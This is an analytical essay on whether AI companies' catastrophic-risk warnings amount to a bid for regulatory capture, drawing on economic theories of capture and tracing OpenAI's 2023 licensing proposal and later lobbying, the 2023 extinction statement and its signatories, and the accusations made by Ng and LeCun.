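# The Charge That AI Catastrophic-Risk Warnings Are a Bid for Regulatory Capture

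## What regulatory capture is and what would show it

Since 2023, some investors, government officials, economists and AI researchers have argued that warnings of an AI catastrophe are a way for leading AI companies to obtain rules that shut out their competitors. They call this regulatory capture, which means that regulated firms steer regulation away from the public interest and towards their own. Their first targets were OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and other AI laboratories. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged the US Senate in 2023 to license powerful models. From 2025 the main targets were Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. The White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic by name that year. Some of the movement's donors fund work on AI risk.

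The charge combines three claims: that a company would profit from a rule, that it issued its warnings to get the rule, and that the public would be worse off as a result. Any of these could be true without the others. Economists and political scientists have studied this combination for half a century, mostly in the cases of railroads, airlines, banks and drug companies. Both the suspicion and the means of checking it come from their work.

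### Why a firm might want regulation

The best-known statement of the idea is George Stigler's 1971 article, *The theory of economic regulation*. Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which then operates "primarily for its benefit". He rejected the view that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public, and treated burdensome rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, as exceptions. The article never uses the words "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, though readers have come to identify it with the idea.

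Stigler asked why American oil companies had used their political power to win import quotas rather than cash subsidies. The quotas cost consumers some $5 billion a year in higher prices, and the companies would have found half that sum in cash just as attractive. He answered that they would have had to share a subsidy with every newcomer it drew into the business, while a limit on entry or output keeps the gain with existing firms. He therefore hypothesized that every industry with enough political power will seek an entry barrier, a cost or requirement that falls harder on new or small firms than on established ones. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line to start since its creation in 1938.

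The article's main statistical test concerned trucks. In the early 1930s every US state limited their size and weight, and railroads had reason to want low limits because they were losing short-haul freight to trucks. Stigler found that limits were looser where longer average rail hauls made trucks less of a threat, where farmers owned more trucks, and where the roads were better. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors together accounted for about half of the variation between states. This correlation fits the theory but doesn't show what any railroad did. The rules in Texas and Louisiana are harder to explain innocently, because they let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train.

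Stigler did not think the biggest firms always benefit most. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, and under the oil quotas of 1959 the smallest refineries received import rights equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 per cent. Later readers have also found "as a rule" too strong, and an essay in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, lists the phrase first among the article's weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman prefers a milder version, described in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), in which rules that do good on balance can still favour large firms. An established company can bear the cost of proving a new drug safe and effective far more easily than a small innovator can, and the compliance costs of the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market.

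Rules that enrich an industry still need political support, and few voters will back a rule for the sake of someone else's profits. In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* where that support can come from. In an earlier government job reviewing costly regulations, he had met company representatives who feared that the reviewers might get some of those regulations removed. He explained their fear by comparison with the laws that close American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for such laws out of conviction, and bootleggers support them because the closures take away their legal competition for a day. The paper's title is now used for any coalition in which sincere moral advocates and firms that stand to profit back the same rule.

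Sixteen years later, Yandle argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that Baptists care about the principle of a rule and bootleggers about its details. Bootleggers would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, for example, but never a ban on drinking it. Signs of their influence would therefore appear in clauses that exempt existing plants, set stricter limits for new ones or require a particular technology. Yandle also described cases from the climate politics of the late 1990s in which "the bootleggers show up in Baptist costumes", such as corn growers who defended their ethanol subsidy by appealing to global warming. The charge against the AI companies often takes this form, casting the same company as both Baptist and bootlegger.

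### How a rule can hurt a rival

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how a firm can gain by burdening its competitors. A company that tries to drive others out by selling below cost loses money first, and the largest company loses the most. Raising rivals' costs instead brings a profit at once, even if the rivals stay in the market, and it can be cheap. The paper's example is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

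The model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. The dominant firm sells a quantity *x* at price *p* and chooses *a*, the strength of its strategy for raising rivals' costs. Its profit is *px − C(x, a)*, where *C* is its own cost. Its sales equal total demand minus the fringe's supply, *x = D(p) − S(p, a)*. A higher *a* raises the fringe's costs, so the fringe supplies less at any given price and the price goes up. It may also raise the dominant firm's costs. The strategy is profitable if, at the firm's old level of output, it raises the price by more than it raises the firm's average cost. How far the price rises depends on the buyers. If they would abandon the product at the slightest increase, the strategy earns nothing.

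A firm can want a rule that is expensive for everyone, including itself, so the fact that a proposed rule would cost an AI company money does not rule out a bid for regulatory capture. A heavier burden on small firms does not prove such a bid either. If customers can turn to suppliers the rule does not reach, the price cannot rise far and the large firm gains little in return for its compliance costs. Salop and Scheffman also allow for a case in which the strategy increases demand for the product and buyers end up better off despite a higher price. A safety standard that gave customers good reason to trust AI systems might have that effect.

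Most of the AI rules in dispute apply to frontier developers (also called frontier labs), the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) gives the usual reasons for singling them out: there are few of them, so regulators can keep track of them, and dangerous new capabilities will probably appear in their models first. Lawmakers have often drawn the line with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. This is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetical step. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 1047 bill and a US executive order, since rescinded, all used compute thresholds.

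A compute threshold at first burdens the largest developers and exempts small ones, so it appears to be the opposite of an entry barrier. Ball objects that as computing gets cheaper and the frontier moves, a fixed threshold set for today's leaders will eventually cover smaller firms, which may lack the means to comply. Many thresholds would also have missed "reasoning" models, which were plainly at the frontier but owe much of their ability to a later stage of training.

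A rule can also favor one business model over another, regardless of company size. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, the developer publishes so that anyone can run or modify it. The developer often cannot monitor how people use it, and Ball points out that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, often with little computing power. A law that held developers responsible for preventing misuse would therefore burden a company that publishes its weights much more than one that keeps its model on its own servers, even if the open-weight company were the richer of the two. Ball thinks the benefits of open frontier models currently outweigh the added risks, but he leaves open whether that will hold for future models.

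### What counts as proof

Suspicion of capture is easy to raise, and two Harvard scholars, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the economic historian David Moss, think that academics and commentators alike have been far too quick to confirm it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as the result or process by which regulation, in law or in application, is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". From the definition they draw a standard of proof. Anyone who alleges capture ought to

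- give a defeasible account of the public interest, meaning one definite enough that argument or evidence could show it to be wrong;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- show that the industry acted, with intent, to bring the shift about, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The first requirement is harder to meet for AI than for most industries. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that one can read the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. Capture then means that policy has drifted from the statute's purpose. But much of the argument over AI is about whether to pass a statute at all, and this test can't be applied there. A critic has to say what AI policy would serve the public and defend the answer, which brings back the dispute over how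 dangerous the technology is.

People who allege capture most often skip the last requirement and offer a motive instead. Carpenter and Moss compare this to convicting a son of murdering his father because neighbours heard them quarrel a few days before. Evidence that a firm benefited is not enough either, because any regulation moves money from someone to someone else. The economist Roger Noll warned that a researcher who looks for winners is almost certain to find them. Stigler had recommended looking for them, as a way to infer a law's purpose from its effects.

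Even a document that seems to admit capture may be weak evidence of it. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission could be made useful and would come to see things the railroads' way. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it records a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter, not anything the commission did. They name airline regulation under the Civil Aeronautics Board as the American case closest to meeting their standard, but even there they find proof of industry intent and action elusive. They concede that so strict a standard will miss some real capture, but accept this because they think overdiagnosis is a much more common error.

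Regulators may also favour an industry without any pressure from it. In a field as technical as AI, officials need information that only the companies have. In their *Conclusion* to the same book, Moss and Carpenter cite the political scientist Nolan McCarty's argument that policy in such fields can look friendly to industry even when officials are pursuing the public interest. Companies could exploit this dependence by swamping an agency with technical material. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The finding counts against this channel of influence, but public comments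 can't show whether companies influence policy through private meetings or by lobbying legislators.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public is still better off with the captured rule than with none, and strong if it is not. In the simple version of their model, a rule has benefits *B*, costs *K* and a further loss *C* from capture, and it is worth keeping if *B − K − C* is above some minimum. Proof of weak capture is therefore a reason to repair a rule, not to scrap it. They complain that casual claims of capture often come with demands for abolition.

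### Capture that weakens rules

Stigler described industries that wanted more regulation. Carpenter and Moss call it corrosive capture when an industry uses its influence to weaken or remove regulation instead of using regulation against rivals. This can take the form of lax enforcement, narrowed jurisdiction, or preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the national banks and thrifts they supervised.

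Carpenter and Moss think corrosive capture is probably now considerably more common than the entry-barrier kind. One reason is that a whole industry can agree on wanting lower costs, while an entry barrier helps some of its firms and hurts others. Claims of either kind of capture must meet the same standard of evidence. Carpenter and Moss add that loosening a rule is less likely to count as capture when elected legislators do it than when an agency does it on its own.

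In the AI debate, people who oppose rules can have a commercial interest, just as people who ask for them can. An investor in AI start-ups, or a developer that would rather not publish its safety tests, profits if a bill fails. If a commercial motive were enough to establish capture, it would establish it against nearly everyone who has lobbied on AI.

### A measured case: the EU's data protection law

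There is good evidence that a rule with a public purpose can strengthen the largest firms. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits what companies may do with personal data. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the GDPR's effect on web technology vendors, which supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics, hosting and social media tools. They drew 27,303 sites from the most visited in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. Between late May and early December 2018, they scanned each site up to 14 times through a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which vendors' servers the browser contacted.

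A week after enforcement began, the average site had cut its vendors from 14.5 to 12.4, a drop of 15 per cent. Market concentration rose by 17 per cent, from 146 to 171 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all market shares and runs from near 0 to 10,000 for a monopoly. The researchers pooled every kind of vendor, which keeps the level low, so the change matters more than the level. Without the vendors owned by Google and Facebook, the index fell by 6 per cent, so the whole increase came from those two companies. Both lost customers, but smaller vendors lost more. Google Analytics went from 78 per cent of sites to 72, while Google's share of all links between sites and vendors grew from 28.8 to 31.9 per cent. Among sites that had used Google and a competing advertising vendor and kept only one, 98.9 per cent kept Google.

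By the end of 2018, the number of vendors and the overall concentration had returned to their old levels, though advertising, the category regulators had watched most closely, was still 6.3 per cent more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues trust their first-week figures most because they had only one scan from before the deadline and no valid control group, since the law also applied to foreign sites with European visitors. Sites had already been adding vendors for years, so the later rebound may reflect ordinary growth as well as the law's fading effect. The data contain no prices. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so firms in the study were responding more to the threat of enforcement than to enforcement itself.

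The GDPR study is of limited use as a guide to AI. It supports Peltzman's point that a rule can favour the firms best placed to comply. But concentration rose because thousands of websites chose which suppliers to drop, and AI developers do not have that relationship with their customers. The GDPR also had no exemption for vendors below a certain size, whereas a compute threshold exempts small developers. The study measured who gained but did not examine who lobbied. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the 17 per cent rise in concentration is not evidence of capture unless someone shows that Google or Facebook worked to get the law passed in that form.

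### Four questions for the cases

The theory and the standard of proof together suggest what to ask about any AI rule that critics describe as a bid for capture:

1. Would those giving the warning gain from the rule?
2. Would the rule burden their rivals more than them?
3. Did they press for it when it was a real bill?
4. Did it become law, and whom did it serve?

A yes to the first question shows little, because it establishes only a motive, and most companies have a motive for most of what they say in public. The second question is whether Salop and Scheffman's mechanism would operate. Answering it means following Yandle's advice to read the details of the rule: where the threshold sits, whether it changes over time, what the rule requires of open-weight developers, and whether firms already in the market get easier terms.

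The third is the strongest evidence of intent. A company can call for regulation in general without giving anything up, and may win goodwill by doing so. Once a legislator has proposed a bill with duties, penalties and a date, a company that hoped to use the rule against its rivals should want the bill to pass, and should fight to keep the clauses that hurt those rivals. Letters, testimony and lobbying records show what the company did. If it praised regulation in the abstract and then worked to stop or soften the bill, it looks more like a candidate for the corrosive kind of capture, if any.

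The last question is whether an attempt at capture succeeded. If no rule passed, policy did not shift, so by Carpenter and Moss's definition there was no capture, whatever anyone intended. If a rule did pass, testing for capture means comparing the public's position with what it would have been without the rule. That comparison will be rough for rules a year or two old.

None of this settles whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Drug regulation shields large manufacturers from smaller competitors, but untested drugs can still kill people. A company might be right about the danger and still ask for a rule that mainly serves itself, or it might be sincere but wrong. How much a speaker's interest should lower confidence in a warning is a separate question about testimony that needs its own evidence.

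## OpenAI's 2023 call for licensing and its later reversal

On 16 May 2023, at a hearing on how to regulate AI, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee to license companies like his own. ChatGPT was less than six months old, and OpenAI had released GPT-4, its most capable model at the time, that March. The other two witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had long criticized the industry's methods. Critics have cited Altman's request ever since as an example of an AI company seeking regulatory capture, and they have also argued about what OpenAI did over the next two years.

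### What Altman asked for

In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) urged the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". Developers would have to test such models and have outsiders test them before release, and would also have to publish the results. Registration is a much lighter duty than licensing, because a registered company only has to inform the regulator, while a licensed one needs its permission. At the hearing, Altman spoke mostly of licences.

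Senator John Kennedy asked each witness which two or three rules they would impose if they were king or queen for a day. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), Altman named

- a new agency that would license any project "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away;
- safety standards, consisting of tests a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers;
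- audits by independent experts, who would check the model against those standards.

Altman also agreed with Senator Lindsey Graham that the agency should be able to put a company out of business.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman where the line for licensing would fall. Altman said the easiest measure would be the amount of computation that went into a model, with a threshold that could move up or down as algorithms improved. He preferred a line based on what a model can do, though he thought it would be harder to draw. When Ossoff pressed for examples, Altman suggested the ability to manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs, and the ability to help create new biological agents.

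Altman's answers left it unclear whether the rule would cover anything OpenAI was then selling. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences not for what models could do in 2023 but for models approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can match people at most intellectual work. But he had earlier told Senator Josh Hawley that current models' ability to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns. If that ability were enough to require a licence, GPT-4 might already have needed one.

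Altman was more consistent about small companies. When Senator Peter Welch asked him about the dangers of a new agency, he said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He warned against burdens that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". He proposed a different framework for start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects, but one that still included some rules, because a small model can also do serious harm.

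Marcus spoke next and called the danger regulatory capture. He feared rules that would do little for the public but impose "so much burden that only the big players can do it". Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and proposed that Congress let injured people sue AI companies instead. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that rules could help "the big guys to get bigger". The senators therefore heard the objection before any of Altman's outside critics published it.

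IBM did not want the agency. Montgomery asked for rules on particular uses of AI, not on the technology itself, and wanted existing regulators to do most of the enforcement. Carpenter and Moss's point that an entry barrier divides an industry may help explain this. IBM sold AI tools to other businesses, and it's hard to see how licensing frontier models would have helped it.

### OpenAI's and Microsoft's fuller proposals

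Six days after the hearing, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever set out a more ambitious plan in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which dealt with future systems far more capable than even AGI. They proposed an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. It would inspect AI systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. These powers would apply to any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. Companies could adopt parts of the plan voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then make them law.

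Below the threshold, the three wanted companies and open-source projects to be free of "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". They judged the risks of existing systems to be comparable to those of other internet technologies. By that reasoning, the exemption covered GPT-4 and OpenAI's other products as well as start-ups' work.

On 25 May, Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, published its own plan, *Governing AI*. In it, the company's president, Brad Smith (2023), endorsed Altman's call for licences and supported a new regulator to issue them. A developer would have to give notice of large training runs, assess the model for dangerous capabilities and have internal and outside experts test it extensively before release. Monitoring would continue afterwards. Smith thought compute was a poor long-term measure of what a model can do, but he was willing to start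 with a compute threshold and soon replace it with one based on capabilities. He gave GPT-4 as an example of the new class of models that made such rules necessary, so Microsoft's licensing rules might have covered GPT-4, which OpenAI's scheme would have exempted.

Smith also wanted the government to license the data centres where developers train and run these models. Under his plan, AI systems that control power grids, water supplies and other critical infrastructure could run only in licensed centres. Microsoft had an obvious interest in this. It owned the Iowa supercomputer, with more than 10,000 advanced chips, on which OpenAI had built GPT-4, and sold access to the model through its cloud service. Smith wrote that licences need not be reserved for giant cloud companies and that a developer could qualify with its own data centre. But a large cloud company would already have met most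 of the conditions he listed, which included cybersecurity, physical security and possibly compliance with export controls.

### The critics' case

At the hearing, Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation. A week later, The Dispatch's *The Worst Possible Reason to Support New AI Regulation* answered that established firms have been asking for it for a very long time. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI regulation needs a light touch* gave the economic reason, which is Salop and Scheffman's mechanism applied to OpenAI: a strong central regulator can impose entry barriers on newcomers, and established firms can profit from raising their rivals' regulatory costs.

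Bruce Yandle applied his own theory to Altman in Reason, a libertarian magazine. He wrote that Altman's appeal to public safety supplied the "Baptist" half of the coalition. He compared the proposed licences to the printing rights that Elizabeth I granted to a member of the printers' guild to try to control and censor what the English could print.

The investor Marc Andreessen took up the same theory in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay published by his venture capital firm, a16z. He wrote that the Baptists are naive, the bootleggers are cynical, and the bootleggers tend to win, gaining regulatory capture, protection from competition and a cartel. He went further than Yandle and counted the people whom universities, think tanks and campaign groups pay to criticize AI as probable bootleggers. This stretches the theory, because Yandle's bootlegger profits from the rule itself, and a researcher's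 salary does not depend in the same way on whether a licensing law passes. Andreessen's complaint about companies is closer to the original. On a podcast that Fortune (2023) reported on in July, he said that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel", in which nobody could enter the AI business without "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people".

Another venture capitalist, Bill Gurley, gave a talk on regulatory capture in which he described cases from telecommunications and health care and warned that established AI companies were asking for similar protection. Both men invested in start-ups, so they too had a commercial motive.

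Samuel Crombie, a former Microsoft AI product manager, and Jack Nicastro gave the fullest version of the argument on the economics website Econlib in July 2024, more than a year after the hearing. They reasoned that OpenAI, which had added a profit-making arm in 2019, had investors to reward and could do so either by constantly improving ChatGPT or by getting the government to limit the number of competitors. They did not object to the profits OpenAI earned from being early to the market or from its partnership with Apple, because these also created value for customers. They summed up the licensing proposal as "Hurdles, obstacles, and barriers to entry" and saw it as an attempt to earn money without creating value.

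Crombie and Nicastro also complained that Altman had spoken vaguely of things going wrong instead of naming specific dangers, but the transcript shows that he had named self-copying models and new biological agents. They mention his private meetings with senators and a dinner with members of the House, but don't discuss the exemptions he proposed. O'Brien (2023) reported in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems* that dozens of lawmakers attended the dinner, which took place the night before the hearing. Few start-ups have the advantage of such access, but it shows only that Altman had the means to influence Congress.

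Altman has dismissed the concern about capture as a "transparently, intellectually dishonest response", according to another article in Reason. The exemptions are a more substantial answer to that concern, but whether they are adequate depends on how a licence would have worked.

### How a licence could keep competitors out

If Congress had passed the scheme, the licence could have held a new company back in several ways after it trained a model just above the threshold.

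1. It cannot sell the model until the regulator approves it. While it waits, it pays for staff and computing power with no revenue from the model, and OpenAI goes on selling models that already have approval.
2. Tests and audits cost roughly the same for a model with a thousand customers as for one with a hundred million, so the cost per customer is much higher for the newcomer. OpenAI had already spent more than six months testing GPT-4, with help from outside experts. A rule that required this kind of testing would have changed little for it.
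3. Somebody has to write the tests, and much of the expertise is inside the leading companies. Altman promised to send the senators a list of dangerous capabilities to test for, and Smith offered Microsoft's help in defining both the threshold and the conditions for a licence. Standards that follow the leaders' own practice suit the leaders' own products.
4. An open-weight developer might be unable to comply at all, because Smith's plan required monitoring after release and no regulator can effectively withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.
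5. With fewer companies selling the most capable models, those that remain can charge more.

The last step fails if a model just below the threshold, or a foreign one, is nearly as good.

The broadest version of the charge fails because of the exemptions. Most AI companies would never have needed a licence or the fleet of lawyers that Andreessen described. A hospital software company or a university laboratory would have been no worse off, while OpenAI and Google would have faced a new regulator with the power to shut them down.

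The exemptions help a company less if it wants to challenge the leaders, because it would lose its exemption at about the point where its models could compete with OpenAI's best. When Senator Cory Booker asked about the concentration of power in a few companies, Altman pointed to the new businesses building products on OpenAI's models. Those businesses were OpenAI's customers, so sparing them from regulation would have helped its sales. He also praised start-ups that create their own models and, as GeekWire reported from the hearing, called for "incredible scrutiny on us and our competitors".

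A licence might also have added little to the barriers that challengers already faced. Altman told Booker that few companies would ever train frontier models because of the resources required. Crombie and Nicastro put the price of a suitable chip at about $40,000 and OpenAI's needs at tens of thousands of chips. Ten thousand chips would cost $400 million. A company that can raise that much can also afford auditors, so the cost of compliance alone would rarely have kept it out. But a refused or long-delayed licence could have, and a licensing agency that became friendly with the companies it supervised would have had the same power to turn newcomers away as the airline regulator in Stigler's article.

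The proposal's effect would also have depended on whether the threshold changed, and Altman allowed for changes in either direction. Lowering it to keep up with more efficient algorithms would have brought in smaller developers, while a fixed threshold would have been open to Ball's objection. No one drafted these details. The proposal would have burdened OpenAI first, but it could also have become a barrier to entry for the few companies able to challenge OpenAI, and would more likely have become one for those that publish their model weights.

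### What OpenAI did about actual rules

At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal remarked that many industries tell the Senate they are "all in favor of rules, but not those rules", and then dislike every rule proposed. He thought these witnesses' willingness was genuine.

The EU was further along than Congress. TIME magazine reported that OpenAI lobbied EU officials to soften the AI Act while they were drafting it. The company did not want general-purpose models like its own to be classed as high-risk by default and so face strict duties. This is technically compatible with Altman's testimony, since he told Hirono that the models of the day did not need licences, but OpenAI was still using its influence to lighten binding duties in an actual draft law.

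On the day of the hearing, O'Brien saw no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping new rules. Blumenthal and Hawley did publish a legislative framework that included licensing. Microsoft welcomed it that September in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), saying that it embraced many of the principles Microsoft favoured, but hoped that it would make more room for AI's opportunities. Congress has never enacted a licensing regime for AI models. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have regulated frontier models without requiring a licence.

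In a submission on federal AI policy, OpenAI later asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. Preempting state laws can serve the public, because fifty different sets of rules are costly to follow and a good federal law could replace them. If no federal law replaces them, companies have fewer duties.

Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 for a hearing about competition with China. He told Senator Ted Cruz that winning would take "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Sharon Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*, noted that he had mentioned AI safety dozens of times in 2023 and that such references were now notably absent. Part of the contrast comes from the senators' questions, which were mostly about safety and regulation in 2023 and mostly about how the United States could stay ahead in 2025.

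OpenAI's written position changed less than Altman's tone. Its later statement, *AI progress and recommendations*, calls for minimal new burdens on most developers, open-source models and almost all uses of existing technology. It rejects a "50-state patchwork" and treats superintelligence separately. The 2023 post by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had also exempted existing systems and reserved strict oversight for future ones. But the existing systems covered by the later statement could do far more than GPT-4, which was the existing technology in 2023. An exemption for whatever is current covers more capable models with each release, so a company that relies on it may never become subject to the oversight it proposed.

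### Three readings of the record

Suspicious readers can see the reversal as OpenAI dropping an attempt at capture, which would explain both the request and the retreat. In 2023 OpenAI had a clear lead, which a licence might have protected. By 2025, Altman told Cruz that the American lead over China was "not a huge amount of time". If a licence bound American companies but left buyers free to use comparable Chinese models, it would have raised OpenAI's costs without removing its rivals. By Salop and Scheffman's reasoning, it would no longer have been worth having.

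OpenAI's conduct in Europe counts against this reading. A company that wanted to use regulation against smaller rivals could have pressed for duties in the AI Act that it could afford and they could not. OpenAI instead sought lighter duties for general-purpose models, which would have helped other developers of such models too. Altman's testimony and his dinner with lawmakers are some evidence of the action that Carpenter and Moss's standard requires, but they came with a public request to spare small companies, and when OpenAI lobbied on a real draft, it sought looser rules.

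OpenAI's leaders may have believed what they said in 2023 and later changed their minds. Marcus, who was no ally of the company, told the senators that anyone sitting next to Altman could see he was sincere about his fears. Altman also testified that he owned no equity in OpenAI, and later that month he signed a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. None of this is strong evidence. People are bad at judging sincerity from demeanour, and a chief executive without shares still gains power and reputation when the company succeeds.

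OpenAI's staff also changed. Goldman writes that by the summer of 2024, half of the people who worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left, including Sutskever, who co-wrote the superintelligence post. By May 2025, almost a fifth of the company worked in sales. An organization can change its position because the people who held the old one have left, even if everyone was sincere.

It's harder to explain why the change went in this direction. In 2023 Altman said that licensing would become necessary as models grew more powerful, but by 2025 they had grown more powerful and he asked for less regulation. New evidence could justify that, such as tests showing that the dangers were smaller than he had feared, but Goldman reports that he argued in 2025 from competition with China. He had already raised that concern in 2023, when he told Welch that regulation could slow American companies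 and let China get ahead. He seems to have given it much more weight in 2025, when doing so also suited his company and a friendlier Senate.

The record best fits a third possibility, that OpenAI gave up little by supporting regulation. The strict rules were to apply to systems it had not yet built, above a threshold nobody had defined, under an agency that Congress showed no sign of creating. In return, Altman got a warm reception from the senators and a part in shaping the discussion. When lawmakers in Brussels and California proposed duties that would have applied soon, OpenAI resisted them. Blumenthal had described this pattern of an industry that supports regulation in general but opposes each specific rule.

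Even so, supporting licensing carried some risk for the companies. Altman invited Congress to create a body that could shut down his company, and he could not easily have withdrawn the proposal if the senators had acted on it quickly. Microsoft published a detailed plan that would have required licences for its own data centres. How little the companies risked is also weak evidence about what they believed, because someone who sincerely thought that only future systems were dangerous would have proposed much the same exemptions, and might have opposed the EU's draft for covering the wrong systems.

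Congress passed no licensing law, so OpenAI's 2023 proposal did not lead to regulatory capture, whatever the company intended. Its lobbying over the EU's AI Act is a better candidate, though for corrosive capture, in which industry weakens regulation. To prove it, a critic would have to show that the softer text served the public worse and that OpenAI was responsible for an appreciable part of the softening, even though other companies were lobbying on the same law.

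## The 2023 extinction statement and the motives of those who signed it

On 30 May 2023, two weeks after he asked the Senate for AI licensing, Altman joined the heads of two rival laboratories in warning that AI might wipe out humanity. They signed a single 22-word sentence published by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that does research and advocacy on AI risk. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

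Critics could examine the costs of Altman's licensing plan and who would have benefited from it. The extinction statement doesn't specify how to reduce the risk or who should do it, so a critic who calls it a bid for regulatory capture is making a claim about why people signed.

### Who signed

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day it was published, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), and more signed later. The online list in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives nearly every signatory's job, which is a rough guide to what each stood to gain. Among the first hundred names, about half held posts at universities or research institutes and about a quarter worked for companies developing AI models. The rest included politicians, former officials and founders of other technology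 companies. The best-known people come first, so the proportions may differ further down.

The company heads who signed had the most to gain from a rule that kept out rivals and the most to lose from one that stopped their work. Among them were Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI. Mostaque fits the charge badly, because Stability AI was known for publishing its models' weights, and critics expected strict rules to hurt open-weight developers most. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed, and CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon. These absences count against the claim that talk of extinction is good business for any large AI company, but they fit a narrower charge that the warning suited only some companies' strategies.

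Dozens of the signatories were researchers and engineers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Start-up employees often own shares, so they had a stake in their employer's success, but one engineer's signature would hardly have affected that success. Some had a professional interest instead, because they worked on AI safety, which matters more if the danger is real. At least two Meta employees signed, although Meta's leaders had not.

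Most of the academics had no obvious commercial stake. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the climate scientist Alan Robock would have gained nothing from a licensing law. But some academics had ties to AI companies, then or later. Samuel Bowman of New York University and Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto also listed posts at Anthropic. Anca Dragan signed as a Berkeley professor and by 2026 was head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (Fortune, 2026). Other signatories worked for foundations and charities that fund or carry out research on AI risk, which gave them a different kind of interest.

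### Ng and LeCun accuse the companies

In late October 2023, days before the British government's AI safety summit, two prominent researchers accused the companies of spreading fear for their own benefit. Andrew Ng, who had co-founded the research team Google Brain and taught Altman at Stanford, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" (Business Insider, *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight*, 2023). He added that lobbyists had used this fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers.

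Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, wrote on X that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei were "doing massive corporate lobbying". He predicted that the rules they wanted would end open-source AI and leave a few companies on the American West Coast and in China in control, according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*.

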